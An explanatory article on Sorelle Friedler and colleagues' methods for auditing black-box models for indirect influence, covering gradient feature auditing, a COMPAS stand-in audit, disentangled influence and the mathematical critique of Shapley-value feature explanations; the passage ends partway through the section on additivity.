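# Sorelle Friedler on auditing black-box models and the limits of Shapley-value explanations

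## What it means for a feature to influence a model

Sorelle Friedler is the Shibulal Family Professor of Computer Science at Haverford College in Pennsylvania and works on the fairness and interpretability of machine learning. In 2021 and 2022 she served in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where she co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Her main co-authors on explaining models' decisions are Suresh Venkatasubramanian, now at Brown University, Carlos Scheidegger, who was at the University of Arizona when the papers appeared, and I. Elizabeth Kumar, who earned her doctorate at Brown.

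A machine-learning model takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. Each kind of fact is a feature. A lender's model, for example, might have income, age and zip code among its features and predict how likely an applicant is to repay. Someone who wants to know whether the model is fair, or whether its predictions depend on an accidental pattern in the data, will ask which features influence its predictions. This is hard to answer because features overlap. A zip code carries some information about income and, in a segregated city, a good deal about race. When two features carry much the same information but only one appears in the model's formula, it is unclear whether the other also has influence.

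Friedler and her co-authors came to this problem through discrimination law. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014), which appeared at a data-mining conference in 2015, proposed a test for unintended bias in a data set. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (Adler, Falk and colleagues, 2016) adapted the idea behind that test to audit finished models. A longer journal version followed in 2018 and, according to Friedler's curriculum vitae (2025), won the journal's best-paper award for 2021. *Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that also handles single predictions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argued that Shapley values, by then a popular way of scoring features, fail as general-purpose explanations.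 *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure of what those scores leave out.

### Auditing from the outside

An observer can see a black-box model's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. The owner may keep the model secret or give outsiders only an interface that returns predictions. Some models are opaque even to their designers. Auditing here means feeding the model chosen inputs and studying its outputs, which requires only suitable data and permission to run the model.

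In a set of slides titled *Interpreting and Auditing Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Friedler listed three ways to study a feature's influence on a model. An auditor can train a simple, readable model, such as a small decision tree, to copy the black box's outputs and then study the copy, but the copy is a different model. An auditor can also replace one feature with random noise and measure how much the predictions worsen. Or the auditor can remove a feature along with whatever the other features reveal about it, and then measure how much the predictions worsen.

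All of these are post-hoc explanations, which use a separate method after training to explain the model's output. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand directly, but this is not always possible and may reduce accuracy. An outside auditor rarely gets to choose which kind of model is built.

Audits also differ in scope. Marx and colleagues gave the example of automated hiring, where one might ask whether gender affected outcomes across all applicants or the decision about one person. The 2016 audit addresses the first question, since it measures accuracy over a whole data set. Shapley-value methods, in their most common form, address the second by dividing a single prediction among the features. Scores from the two are therefore not directly comparable, though the same problem with overlapping features arises in both.

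### Redlining and the trouble with proxies

The standard example is redlining, the denial of loans by neighbourhood. Suppose a lender removes race from its data to comply with the law but keeps zip code. In a segregated city, zip code is closely correlated with race, so the lender's model can still treat Black and white applicants differently. Zip code is then a proxy, a feature that carries information about another feature.

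Suppose an auditor scrambles the race column in a file of applicants and runs the model again, and the outputs stay the same. The test correctly shows that race has no direct influence, meaning that changing race while holding every other feature fixed does not change the output. But it does not measure race's indirect influence, which is the effect that information about race has on the output through proxies for race.

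The test would still fail if race were restored to the model. If the model relied on both race and zip code, scrambling race alone would leave most of the signal in place. *Auditing Black Box Models*, a set of tutorial slides, attributes this failure to more than one variable carrying the signal.

The auditor wants to remove from zip code, and from every other feature, only the part that reveals race. Adler and colleagues gave two reasons not to scramble race and zip code together instead. Zip code may hold information that bears legitimately on the loan and has nothing to do with race, and scrambling would destroy that too. Scrambling would also miss any other proxies that nobody has thought to include.

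The two kinds of influence can be arbitrarily far apart. Marx and colleagues described a data set in which one feature accounts for half of all the direct influence. A second feature is a perfect proxy for the first, so anyone who knows its value also knows the first one's, but under a direct audit it scores zero, as if it were irrelevant.

### Predicting one feature from the others

Measuring indirect influence requires estimating how much the remaining features reveal about a given feature. Throughout her work, Friedler uses the 2015 paper's method, which is to try to predict the feature from the others. If a good predictor can recover race from zip code, income and the rest, the data still contains that information, whether or not it has a column labelled "race".

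The paper took its problem from US law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose intelligence test and high school diploma requirements screened out Black applicants without mentioning race. The resulting doctrine, disparate impact, covers selection procedures that look neutral but produce widely different outcomes for different groups. Feldman and colleagues adopted the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's rule of thumb that disparate impact exists if the minority group's selection rate is no more than 80% of the majority's. Such an impact is not automatically illegal, since an employer can plead business necessity. They then imagined Alice, who runs a hiring algorithm, and Bob, who must check it without access to it. If Bob cannot predict the protected attribute from the other attributes, Alice's algorithm counts as fair with respect to Bob on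 that data. They noted that it makes no functional difference whether Alice uses race or a set of proxies with the same effect.

Hiring decisions that have a disparate impact can be used to predict group membership. Suppose an employer hires 50% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants, a ratio of exactly 80%. Someone who knows only the hiring decisions guesses "majority" for everyone hired and "minority" for everyone rejected. The guesses are wrong for 50% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants. The average of these, called the balanced error rate, is 45%, slightly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss, so the decisions contain some information about group membership. The same relationship can be used to rule out disparate impact. If no predictor using the remaining features can get its balanced error rate down to 45%, then no hiring rule based on those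 features that accepts 40% of minority applicants can breach the 80% rule.

For a general minority selection rate β, the paper's threshold is 1/2 − β/8. The test weakens as β falls. At a selection rate of 4%, the threshold is 49.5%, which is very hard to tell from chance. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants it had no intention of hiring, which lowers β.

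If nothing in the data reveals race, race cannot influence the output. If the data do reveal race, a model still may not use it. For example, a model could base its predictions on income alone and ignore a highly revealing zip code. The 2015 test certifies a data set against every model that anyone might build on it, which is a strong guarantee but describes any one model poorly. To measure a feature's influence on a particular model, Adler and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the other features as little as possible until they no longer revealed the chosen one. They took the resulting loss of accuracy as that feature's influence.

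### Dividing a prediction among its features

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 the economist and mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together. Suppose one worker alone would earn 10, another alone would earn 20, and the pair would earn 50. If the first worker starts, the first adds 10 and the second adds 40. If the second starts, the second adds 20 and the first adds 30. Shapley's rule gives each player their average contribution over all possible orders, so the first worker receives 20 and the second 30, for a total of 50.

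In general, let v(S) be what a group S can earn, with v of the empty group equal to zero. For N players, the Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in it. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly that group comes before i. The rule has a strong pedigree, because it is the only one that pays out the full total and satisfies three further conditions: players who always add the same amount receive the same share, a player who never adds anything receives nothing, and the shares in two games added together are the sums of the shares in each.

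A Shapley-value explanation treats the features as players and the prediction as the total to divide among them. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, which applies this idea to one case at a time, in 2017, and it has since grown into a family of methods. Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output.

A model that takes ten features cannot run on three, whereas a group of workers can work without the others. Somebody therefore has to choose a rule, called the value function, for what the model "predicts" when only some features are known. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) called it "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

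Most Shapley-value explanations use one of two value functions. Here f is the model, x is the case being explained, and X is a case drawn at random from the population.

The conditional value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. It averages the model's output over people who share the known values. If we know only that an applicant has a high income, it averages over the zip codes where high earners tend to live.

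The interventional value function is v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. It keeps the known values fixed and draws the rest from the whole population, regardless of the known values. It now assigns the high earner zip codes from across the city, each as often as it occurs in the population.

The word "interventional" can mislead. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) note in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the intervention is on the numbers that enter the program, and that it implies nothing about what would happen if an actual applicant moved house or got a raise.

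When the known features are independent of the unknown ones, the two functions are equal. Otherwise they generally differ, and a user can't tell from the name "SHAP" which one is being used. Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional function. But KernelSHAP, their method for arbitrary models, assumes independence to make the calculation feasible. As Janzing and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues observed, this means that in practice it computes interventional scores.

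### One model, two answers

The difference is clearest in a model that has two features but uses only one. Let f(x1, x2) = x1, and let x2 be an exact copy of x1 throughout the data. Both features have mean 0, so the average output is 0. In the case to explain, x1 = x2 = 1, so the output is 1, which leaves a total of 1 to divide between the two features.

| Features known | Conditional value | Interventional value |
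|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The key difference is in the third row. Under the conditional function, if we know that x2 is 1, we also know that x1 is 1, so the expected output is 1. Under the interventional function, x1 is still drawn from the whole population, where its mean is 0, regardless of the value of x2.

With two features, each Shapley value is the average of the amounts that feature adds in the two possible orders. In the conditional column, x2 adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its value is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for x1. In the interventional column, x2 adds 0 in either order, so its value is 0 and x1's is 1.

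Exact copies are rare in real data, but correlated features can produce the same effect. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues worked out how the conditional scores depend on the correlation α between two normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, in a linear model. For the model f = x1, at the point where both features equal 1, their formula gives x1 a score of 1 − α/2 and x2 a score of α/2. With a correlation of 0.5, x2 therefore gets a quarter of the credit even though the model does not use it.

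Both answers are calculated correctly. The interventional scores suit someone who wants to know which input to change in order to change the output, because they credit only x1. But someone who wants to know whose information the output reflects has no reason to prefer x1 to its copy. If x1 is zip code and x2 is race, in a city so segregated that one determines the other, this is the redlining case again. The conditional scores split the credit between race and zip code, while the interventional scores give race a zero. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the interpretation of such zeros depends entirely on the value function behind them.

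Kumar and colleagues named this the "indirect influence" debate. They read the conditional function as consistent with the principle of the 2015 and 2016 papers, in which a feature gets credit if it helps to predict the others. They still did not endorse it, because it requires an additional model of how the features relate to one another. The interventional function, however, has to run the model on combinations that never occur, such as an x2 of 1 with an x1 of −1. The choice between crediting the features 0.5 each and crediting them 1 and 0 arises in all of Friedler and her co-authors' work on explanation, including the 2019 paper, which used SHAP scores to measure direct influence a year before the critique appeared.

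## Experiments on known data and an audit of the COMPAS risk score

Adler and colleagues called their method gradient feature auditing, or GFA. It obscures a feature such as race by editing the other features until they no longer reveal it, then measures how much accuracy the unchanged model loses.

### How gradient feature auditing works

The auditor first needs to test whether the data still reveal race. Like the 2015 test, GFA uses the balanced error rate, which gives each group equal weight regardless of size. In a file where 95% of applicants are white, someone who always guesses "white" is wrong only 5% of the time. The balanced error rate is still 50%, because the guess is right for everyone in one group and wrong for everyone in the other.

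A data set is ε-obscured with respect to a feature if every predictor of that feature from the remaining data has a balanced error rate above ε. Adler and colleagues suggested an ε above 0.5 for a feature with two values. Strictly, no data set can meet that standard, because always guessing the same value gives a balanced error rate of exactly 0.5. In practice, the aim is for even the best predictor to do no better than a coin toss.

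The influence of feature i is then

influence(i) = acc(X, Y, f) − acc(X′, Y, f)

where f is the model, X the original data, X′ the obscured data and Y the true outcomes. If the model is right about 80% of applicants on the original file and 70% on the obscured one, the feature's influence is 0.10.

Suppose one group of applicants has test scores of 10, 20 and 30, and another has 30, 40 and 50. Anyone who scores below 30 must belong to the first group. GFA matches the groups by rank and replaces each pair of matched scores with their median. The lowest scores, 10 and 30, become 20, the middle scores, 20 and 40, become 30, and the highest, 30 and 50, become 40. Both groups now have the same scores, so the score no longer reveals the group. Applicants keep their rank within their group, so the score retains much of its other information about them. With larger groups, GFA does the same at every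 percentile. Feldman and colleagues had already shown that shifting values to the median distribution hides the group as well as possible while changing the values as little as possible.

For a feature without a natural order, such as occupation, GFA instead takes the median share of each category across the groups and reassigns as few people as it can to match those shares. To audit a numerical feature such as age, GFA sorts the values into bins and treats each bin as a group.

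Adler and colleagues also related the procedure to the F-test, a standard test of whether groups have different means. If a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in two groups, then after obscuring, the F-test can no longer detect a difference between the groups.

The "gradient" in the name comes from partial obscuring. GFA moves the groups closer together in steps of 0.1, from 0 (the original data) to 1 (fully obscured), and measures accuracy on each of the 11 resulting data sets. At 0.5, the scores in the example would be 15, 25, 35 for one group and 25, 35, 45 for the other.

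Accuracy is a poor measure for the audit when the model is inaccurate to begin with. On the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 people with good or bad credit, the audit ranked features almost arbitrarily. Adler and colleagues then replaced the true outcomes with the model's own predictions on the original data. This measure, which they called consistency, starts at 100% and falls as obscuring features changes the predictions. It gave much smoother curves, and the same three features ranked highest for all three kinds of model: the size of the loan, the state of the applicant's checking account and the number of existing credits. Consistency also suits an outside auditor better, because it doesn't require knowing each applicant's actual outcome.

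The team released its code as a Python package, BlackBoxAuditing. According to the package's page, *Black Box Auditing and Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, the package takes ten obscuring steps by default and does not retrain the model. Its standard examples train a new model on the user's data. To audit an existing model of another type, the user must write a wrapper that passes data to the model and collects its predictions.

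### Results on synthetic and census data

In the clearest test, Adler and colleagues used data with a known answer. They generated 6,000 rows in two equal classes, with the class depending on the row number i. Feature A was i, B was 2i and C was −i, so each alone determined the class. The researchers also included a random feature and a constant one. A decision tree trained on these data used only A, splitting the rows at a single value.

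They compared GFA with a 2014 method by Andreas Henelius and colleagues, which scrambles features at random and so measures direct influence. The table gives consistency scores for the decision tree and for a support vector machine (SVM), which is much harder to interpret. A lower score means more influence.

| Model and method | A | B | C | Random | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, GFA | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.0 |
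| Tree, Henelius method | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SVM, GFA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| SVM, Henelius method | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

For the tree, the Henelius method correctly finds that only A has direct influence. GFA also finds the influence of B and C, which carry the same information as A. Direct audits have a bigger problem with the SVM. Scrambling any one of the three features barely changes its predictions, so even the most important features look minor.

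GFA gives the random feature a score of 0.96, although it should have no influence. This tree ignores the random feature, so it isn't using the random numbers to identify rows, which Adler and colleagues pointed out an overfitted model could do. A more likely cause is that A differs slightly by chance between the bins of random numbers, and evening out those differences moves a few rows across the tree's dividing line.

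They also used the synthetic data to check whether they could safely skip retraining. Models retrained on obscured data had nearly the same losses as the fixed ones.

The Adult Income data cover 48,842 people from the US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The data include education both as a category and as a number. For a decision tree, GFA scored both versions at 0.65, as it should for exact copies, while the Henelius method scored them at 0.98 and 0.92. Marital status and relationship, which overlap heavily but not completely, scored 0.82 and 0.84 under GFA. The Henelius method scored them at 0.87 and 0.99, ranking marital status as the most important feature and relationship near the bottom.

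In 2016, Anupam Datta and colleagues proposed another approach, which identifies a feature's proxies and then looks up the direct influence of each. On the Adult data, with a different model, they found that marital status and relationship were both proxies for sex, but their ranking put marital status first, relationship third and sex ninth. An auditor who looked only at the rank of sex would miss most of the influence that GFA is meant to capture.

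Proxies do not explain every difference between the methods. Capital gain had the most influence of any feature under GFA, at 0.56, but scored 0.94 under the Henelius method. Adler and colleagues suspected that the other features encoded capital gain, but when they tried to predict it from those features, the correlation was only about 0.2. The way GFA sorts numbers into bins may explain some of the gap.

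### Agreement with a direct audit

Adler and colleagues also compared GFA's rankings with those from their own direct audit. They trained a large decision tree to copy each model's outputs, then ranked features by how often they appeared on cases' paths through the tree. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.413 in the 2016 conference paper. In the 2018 journal version, which replaced one of the three data sets, it was 0.263. They concluded in both versions that GFA "closely matches a direct influence audit overall".

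Neither figure supports that phrase. Squaring the correlations shows that one ranking accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other in the 2016 comparison and about 7% in the 2018 one. The reported p-value, below 0.002, means only that the rankings are unlikely to be wholly unrelated. Close agreement would have been odd anyway, since GFA is meant to find influence that a direct audit misses. The synthetic data are much better evidence for the method because the right answer is known for them.

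### Features that reveal race only together

GFA obscures the other features one at a time. Adler and colleagues acknowledged that they therefore could not guarantee it removes all of a feature's influence.

Suppose a lender has two yes-or-no features for each applicant, and half of each racial group has a "yes" on each. The two answers always match for Black applicants and always differ for white applicants. Neither feature alone predicts race, so GFA leaves both unchanged. But a model can recover race perfectly from whether the answers match. If its decisions depend on that, GFA will measure no influence from race.

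A low GFA score therefore does not rule out a feature's influence on a model, particularly a complex model built to find such combinations. A high score is more informative, but a random feature scored 0.96, so small values can be noise.

### The COMPAS audit

COMPAS estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, and US courts use its scores to inform decisions such as sentencing. Its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of 7,215 people in Broward County, Florida. When the scores were wrong, they were more likely to be too high for Black defendants and too low for white defendants.

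In their journal version, Adler and colleagues used ProPublica's data to study what drove the COMPAS scores. They could not run COMPAS and did not have all of its inputs. They kept 6,172 people with complete records and 10 features: race, sex, age, age band, number of prior offences, three counts of juvenile offences, and the description and degree of the current charge. They then trained stand-in models to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person a low, medium or high risk, and audited those models instead.

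Two of the stand-in models, a decision tree and an SVM, each matched the COMPAS rating for 63% of people. Obscuring race lowered the tree's accuracy by 0.24 but the SVM's by only 0.06. Age had a large influence in both models, but the age band had very little, which is surprising for an indirect audit because the band is age grouped into ranges.

The team also trained a third stand-in to see where race mattered. It was a list of 69 if-then rules that reached 75% accuracy, and 36 of the rules mentioned race. For each rule, the team generated versions in which some or all of the features no longer revealed race. They then chose the version least influenced by race among those whose quality stayed within a set tolerance of the original's.

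One rule gave a low rating to people aged 50 or over who were not African-American, had at most three prior offences and faced neither of two particular charges. Every version of this rule that was free of racial influence did no better than picking a rating at random. Another rule gave a low rating to white men over 45 with up to 15 prior offences. Its quality rose from 0.69 to 0.82 when the researchers obscured race completely, so the mention of race had contributed little to the rule's quality.

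At a tolerance of 0.01, the number of rules that mentioned race fell from 36 to 18, but race still influenced 50 of the 69 rules, mostly through other features. Counting the rules that mention race would have been misleading because it could either overstate or understate race's influence.

### What a stand-in can show

These findings do not mean that COMPAS contains rules about race. ProPublica reported that the scores come from 137 questions and that race is not one of them. equivant's *Risk/Needs Assessments* likewise states that race is not used to calculate any risk score. The company's *Official Response to Science Advances* adds that most of the 137 questions assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

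So when a stand-in uses race, race is probably substituting for information that the auditors lacked. The COMPAS questionnaire covers topics such as employment and whether a parent went to jail, but ProPublica's file did not include the answers. Adler and colleagues wrote that the rule for people over 50 identified a group for whom "the recidivism predictor acts differently based on race". The stand-in does act differently based on race for that group, but it does not follow that COMPAS does.

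They were more careful about the audit as a whole, which they presented as a demonstration and a guide to further investigation. They recognised that COMPAS might not use the features that a stand-in model relies on, but argued that measuring indirect influence reduced this problem, because correlated features would show influence anyway. However, the measured influence of race was 0.24 in one model and 0.06 in another that copied COMPAS equally well, which counts against that argument.

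Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, showed that the problem can persist even when two models agree almost perfectly. If older people nearly always earn more, a model that uses only age and one that uses only income will make nearly the same predictions. To tell them apart, an auditor has to run them on unusual cases, such as a young person with a high income. Their proof concerns direct influence, but the practical lesson applies to COMPAS because an auditor who has only a file of past scores cannot run the real program on new cases.

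Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS. They argued that models built on ProPublica's limited features cannot reveal how COMPAS works, because those features act as proxies for the missing ones. This objection applies fully to the GFA audit, though they did not single it out.

They started with people with no criminal history, who should have the lowest possible score for their age. The lowest scores at each age formed a curve, although COMPAS's documentation describes a straight line. These scores fell by 0.056 points a year up to about age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after about 50. They subtracted this curve from the COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race. Including race helped very little, reducing the typical error of their best model from 0.521 to 0.506. They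 concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

They also faulted ProPublica for dividing age into three broad bands. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 against 33 for white defendants, so some of the effect attributed to race could have come from age differences within the bands. This criticism applies less to Adler and colleagues, who also gave their models exact ages.

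The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. GFA counts any influence that race has through age or criminal history as indirect influence. Rudin and colleagues deliberately exclude those two paths. A score that depended only on age and prior arrests could still show racial influence under GFA. Neither method can show whether such a score would be unfair.

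The reconstruction also has weaknesses. Rudin and colleagues noted that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses. They also found that criminal history explained surprisingly little of the score, which left open the possibility that COMPAS relies heavily on survey answers related to poverty.

### Disentangled influence

In 2019, Marx and colleagues found a way to turn an indirect audit into a direct one. They rewrite each person's data as two parts: the feature of interest, p, and a remainder that contains everything else about the person but reveals nothing about p. A decoder can rebuild the original features from the two parts. The auditor attaches the decoder to the front of the model and measures the direct influence of p on the combined model.

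Suppose a model's output is x, and x equals 2p + r, where r is independent of p. The model doesn't take p as an input, so a direct audit assigns p no influence. In the new form, the inputs are p and r, and the decoder computes 2p + r, so raising p by 1 raises the output by 2.

This approach can also handle the pair of yes-or-no features that GFA cannot handle. The remainder could be the first answer alone, which contains no information about race. The decoder would then use race to determine whether the second answer should match the first.

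In practice the separation has to be learned, so Marx and colleagues trained three neural networks together. An encoder compresses the data into the remainder, a decoder reconstructs the original data from the remainder and p, and an adversary predicts p from the remainder alone. Training adjusts the encoder to make the reconstruction more accurate and the adversary's predictions less accurate. Each feature needs its own set of networks, so the method is most practical for a few features of special concern, such as race and sex.

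They measured direct influence with SHAP. Because p is independent of the remainder, the choice between conditional and interventional value functions matters less than usual, though it can still matter if parts of the remainder depend on one another. The method also works with other measures of direct influence, so the later objections to SHAP do not necessarily apply to it. Unlike ordinary SHAP scores, the scores for different features come from different decoders and do not add up to the prediction.

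Marx and colleagues proposed three checks on the quality of an audit:

- **Reconstruction error** is the difference between the original data and the rebuilt data, and should be 0.
- **Prediction error** is the difference between the model's outputs on the two, and should also be 0.
- **Disentanglement error** is the adversary's average squared error in guessing p, divided by the variance of p. It should be 1, the score for always guessing the average. A lower value means that the remainder still reveals p and the audit may miss some influence.

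The last check is only as good as the adversary, since a stronger one might find information that a weaker one missed.

Their first test used a model that adds two random numbers, x and y. The data also included copies such as 2x and x², along with an unrelated number, c. With a perfect, hand-built separation, x, y and all their copies received equal influence and c received none. With a learned separation, the results were similar but noisier, and c wrongly received some influence when the prediction error was high.

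The second test used small images of squares, ellipses and hearts, with a model that identified hearts. A direct audit could not measure the influence of shape because the model's inputs were pixels. The new method correctly ranked shape above position, size and orientation, but the scores were small and the prediction and disentanglement errors were high. GFA could not process the images.

On the Adult Income data, being male had much more indirect than direct influence, as did being a husband. Marx and colleagues compared the results with GFA's, which were mostly close to zero, and judged their own method much better at finding features with possible indirect influence. Their method's wider spread of scores does not establish this, since nobody knows the true influences in the census data. For marriage, they suggested that GFA had missed a combination of features. But for age, GFA found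 a large influence, and the reconstruction error suggested that their own method had missed some of it.

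## The mathematical case against Shapley values as explanations

The mathematical half of Kumar and colleagues' 2020 critique of Shapley values makes two arguments. The first is that both of the usual value functions cause problems when features are related, and the paper called the choice between them a "catch-22". The second is that even when features are unrelated, Shapley values reveal little about a model whose features interact.

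### Conditional scores and redundant features

To use the conditional value function, an analyst has to estimate how the features depend on one another. The model under study usually doesn't contain this information, so the analyst has to build a second model to explain the first, and any errors in the second model carry over into the explanation. An exact calculation also needs a separate estimate for every group of known features, and 20 features form more than a million groups.

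Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) later confirmed, in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, that the difficulty is inherent in the problem. For decision trees, with the data set itself as the population, interventional scores can be computed in a manageable (polynomial) amount of time, but conditional scores are NP-hard, which means no known exact method stays fast in every case.

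The second problem would remain even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each with mean 0, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. The output is 1 and the average output is 0. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected output at 0, because the other has mean 0. The feature revealed second therefore adds the full 1, and averaging over the two possible orders gives each feature a score of 1/2.

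Counting C, an exact copy of B, as a third feature leaves the model and its predictions unchanged. The expected output rises to 1 as soon as A and either copy are included. In four of the six possible orders, at least one copy comes before A, so A completes the pair and gets 2/3. B completes the pair only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B, so each gets 1/6. Together the two copies get 1/3, less than B got without C.

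These figures follow from formulas that Kumar and colleagues derived for any model with a redundant feature. They pointed out that if B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that matches it perfectly, two auditors who disagree about whether to count C as a feature will report different results for the same model.

The interventional function handles this case better. The model doesn't use C, so C gets 0 and the other scores stay at 1/2. But if a programmer rewrote the model to read C instead of B, C would get 1/2 and B would get 0, even though every prediction on real data would be the same.

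### Adding causal knowledge

Some researchers have tried to make conditional scores workable. Kjersti Aas and colleagues (2019) developed ways to estimate how the unknown features depend on the known ones, which addresses the first problem. Christopher Frye and colleagues (2019) addressed redundancy with asymmetric Shapley values, which average over only some of the orders. If B causes C, for example, they use only the orders that put B before C. C then adds nothing, because B has already supplied the same information.

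Kumar and colleagues wrote that this method gives a redundant feature a score of zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. The redundant feature does get zero, but the other scores change in the example above if every permitted order has equal weight. Three orders put B before C: ABC, BAC and BCA. A completes the pair in two of them and B in one, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3, instead of 1/2 each. The scores would stay the same only if the orders were weighted so that A came before B half the time.

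Their main objection was that the scores depend heavily on how much the analyst already knows about what causes what. Supporters see this dependence as an advantage, because the method can use partial causal knowledge. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), for example, applies asymmetric values to genetic data, allowing only groups of features that fit the causal structure.

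Complete causal knowledge doesn't settle how to divide credit among features either. In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) considered a model with two inputs, one of which partly causes the other. Conditional scores give the effect some credit that belongs to its cause, because knowing the effect makes some values of the cause more likely. Asymmetric scores avoid this, but they always add the cause first, so it never gets credit for what it adds in combination with its effect. Sun and colleagues proposed scoring the causal links instead of the features, but this requires a full diagram of the causes, which an outside auditor will rarely have.

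### Interventional scores and impossible inputs

The interventional function needs no model of how the features are related, but it runs the model on out-of-distribution inputs. Kumar and colleagues gave the example of a model with three features, the third always the product of the first two. Suppose the first two are 2 and 3, so the third is 6. To estimate the prediction when only the first two are known, the interventional function keeps the 2 and the 3 and draws the third from the whole population. It might run the model on 2, 3 and −1, a combination that cannot occur.

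The model has learned nothing about such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet those outputs are averaged into the scores. Explanations can also be manipulated, because changing a model's behaviour on inputs that never occur can change its scores without changing any real decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also warns that interventional scores can mislead when features are highly correlated.

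Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly (2019) defended interventional scores because they never credit a feature the model ignores. They imagined a moving company that hires on gender alone. If gender is correlated with the ability to lift heavy objects, conditional scores give some of the credit to lifting ability, which makes the model look less biased than it is. The argument is strong there, but in the redlining case the same property is a drawback, because a score of zero for race hides what the auditor is looking for.

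Janzing and colleagues' point that the intervention is on the program's inputs, not on the world, is also a defence of the impossible inputs. On this view, the model's output for 2, 3 and −1 is a fact about the program like any other. That is a good answer for someone who wants to know how the program works, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model treats real applicants, since no applicant will ever have those values.

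### Does the objection apply to GFA?

Gradient feature auditing, which Friedler and her co-authors developed, also runs an unchanged model on altered data, so the out-of-distribution objection should apply to it too. It edits features one at a time without preserving the relationships among them.

Suppose everyone in one group has the values 1, 1 and 1 for the same three features, and everyone in the other has 3, 3 and 9. GFA moves each feature to the midpoint between the groups, so everyone gets 2, 2 and 5. But the third value must be the product of the first two, which is 4, so no real person could have these values. If the model's accuracy falls, some of the loss may come from its unreliable behaviour on impossible rows rather than from the loss of information about the group.

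The problem is probably milder for GFA than for interventional scores. GFA changes the data as little as possible and keeps people in the same order within their group, while the interventional function can give anyone a value from anywhere in the population. Partial obscuring also changes the data less. Adler and colleagues found that retraining made little difference on their synthetic data. This is mildly reassuring, but the features in that data were simple multiples of one another. An auditor could check how far the altered rows lie from real ones before trusting a large influence score.

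The 2019 method has some protection against unrealistic data. It separates each person's data into a feature and a remainder independent of that feature, so combining one person's feature with another's remainder should give a plausible person. This depends on how well the networks have learned the separation and on whether the decoder turns new combinations into realistic data.

### Different questions and different defaults

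Many researchers now hold that the right value function depends on the question. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, called the choice "not a settled matter" and treated the two kinds of score as estimates of different quantities. Sarpong and Commey argued that every attribution method relies on assumptions, so researchers should report them along with the scores.

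Choosing a value function that fits the question doesn't remove the objections to either kind of score. With conditional scores, you still have to decide whether to count C, and interventional scores still rely on impossible inputs.

Users may also not know which kind of score their software computes. SHAP's tree explainer defaults to "auto", according to its documentation. With this setting, it computes interventional scores if the user supplies a background data set. Otherwise it uses a "path-dependent" method, which fills in unknown features according to how many training examples went down each branch of the tree. Two analysts can therefore get different kinds of score for the same model if only one of them supplies a data set. The tree explainer in shapiq, a package that also scores interactions, defaults to the path-dependent method.

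Kumar and colleagues classed the path-dependent method as conditional, but noted that it cannot credit a feature the trees do not use, because the trees hold no information about that feature. In the redlining case, it would assign race a value of zero, as an interventional method would.

Researchers also disagree about which version of Shapley values is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, while Marzouk and colleagues note that TreeSHAP, like KernelSHAP, typically computes interventional scores.

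### The additivity objection

The second part of the 2020 argument concerns additivity, and it applies even when all features are independent and the two value functions agree. Additivity requires a player's Shapley value in the sum of two games to equal the sum of its Shapley values in each game. Kumar and colleagues cited a game theory textbook in which Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein call this condition "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others.

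Additivity suits models that are sums. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is β(x − E[X]), its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. A feature gets a high score if it has a large coefficient or an unusual value, as most people would expect.

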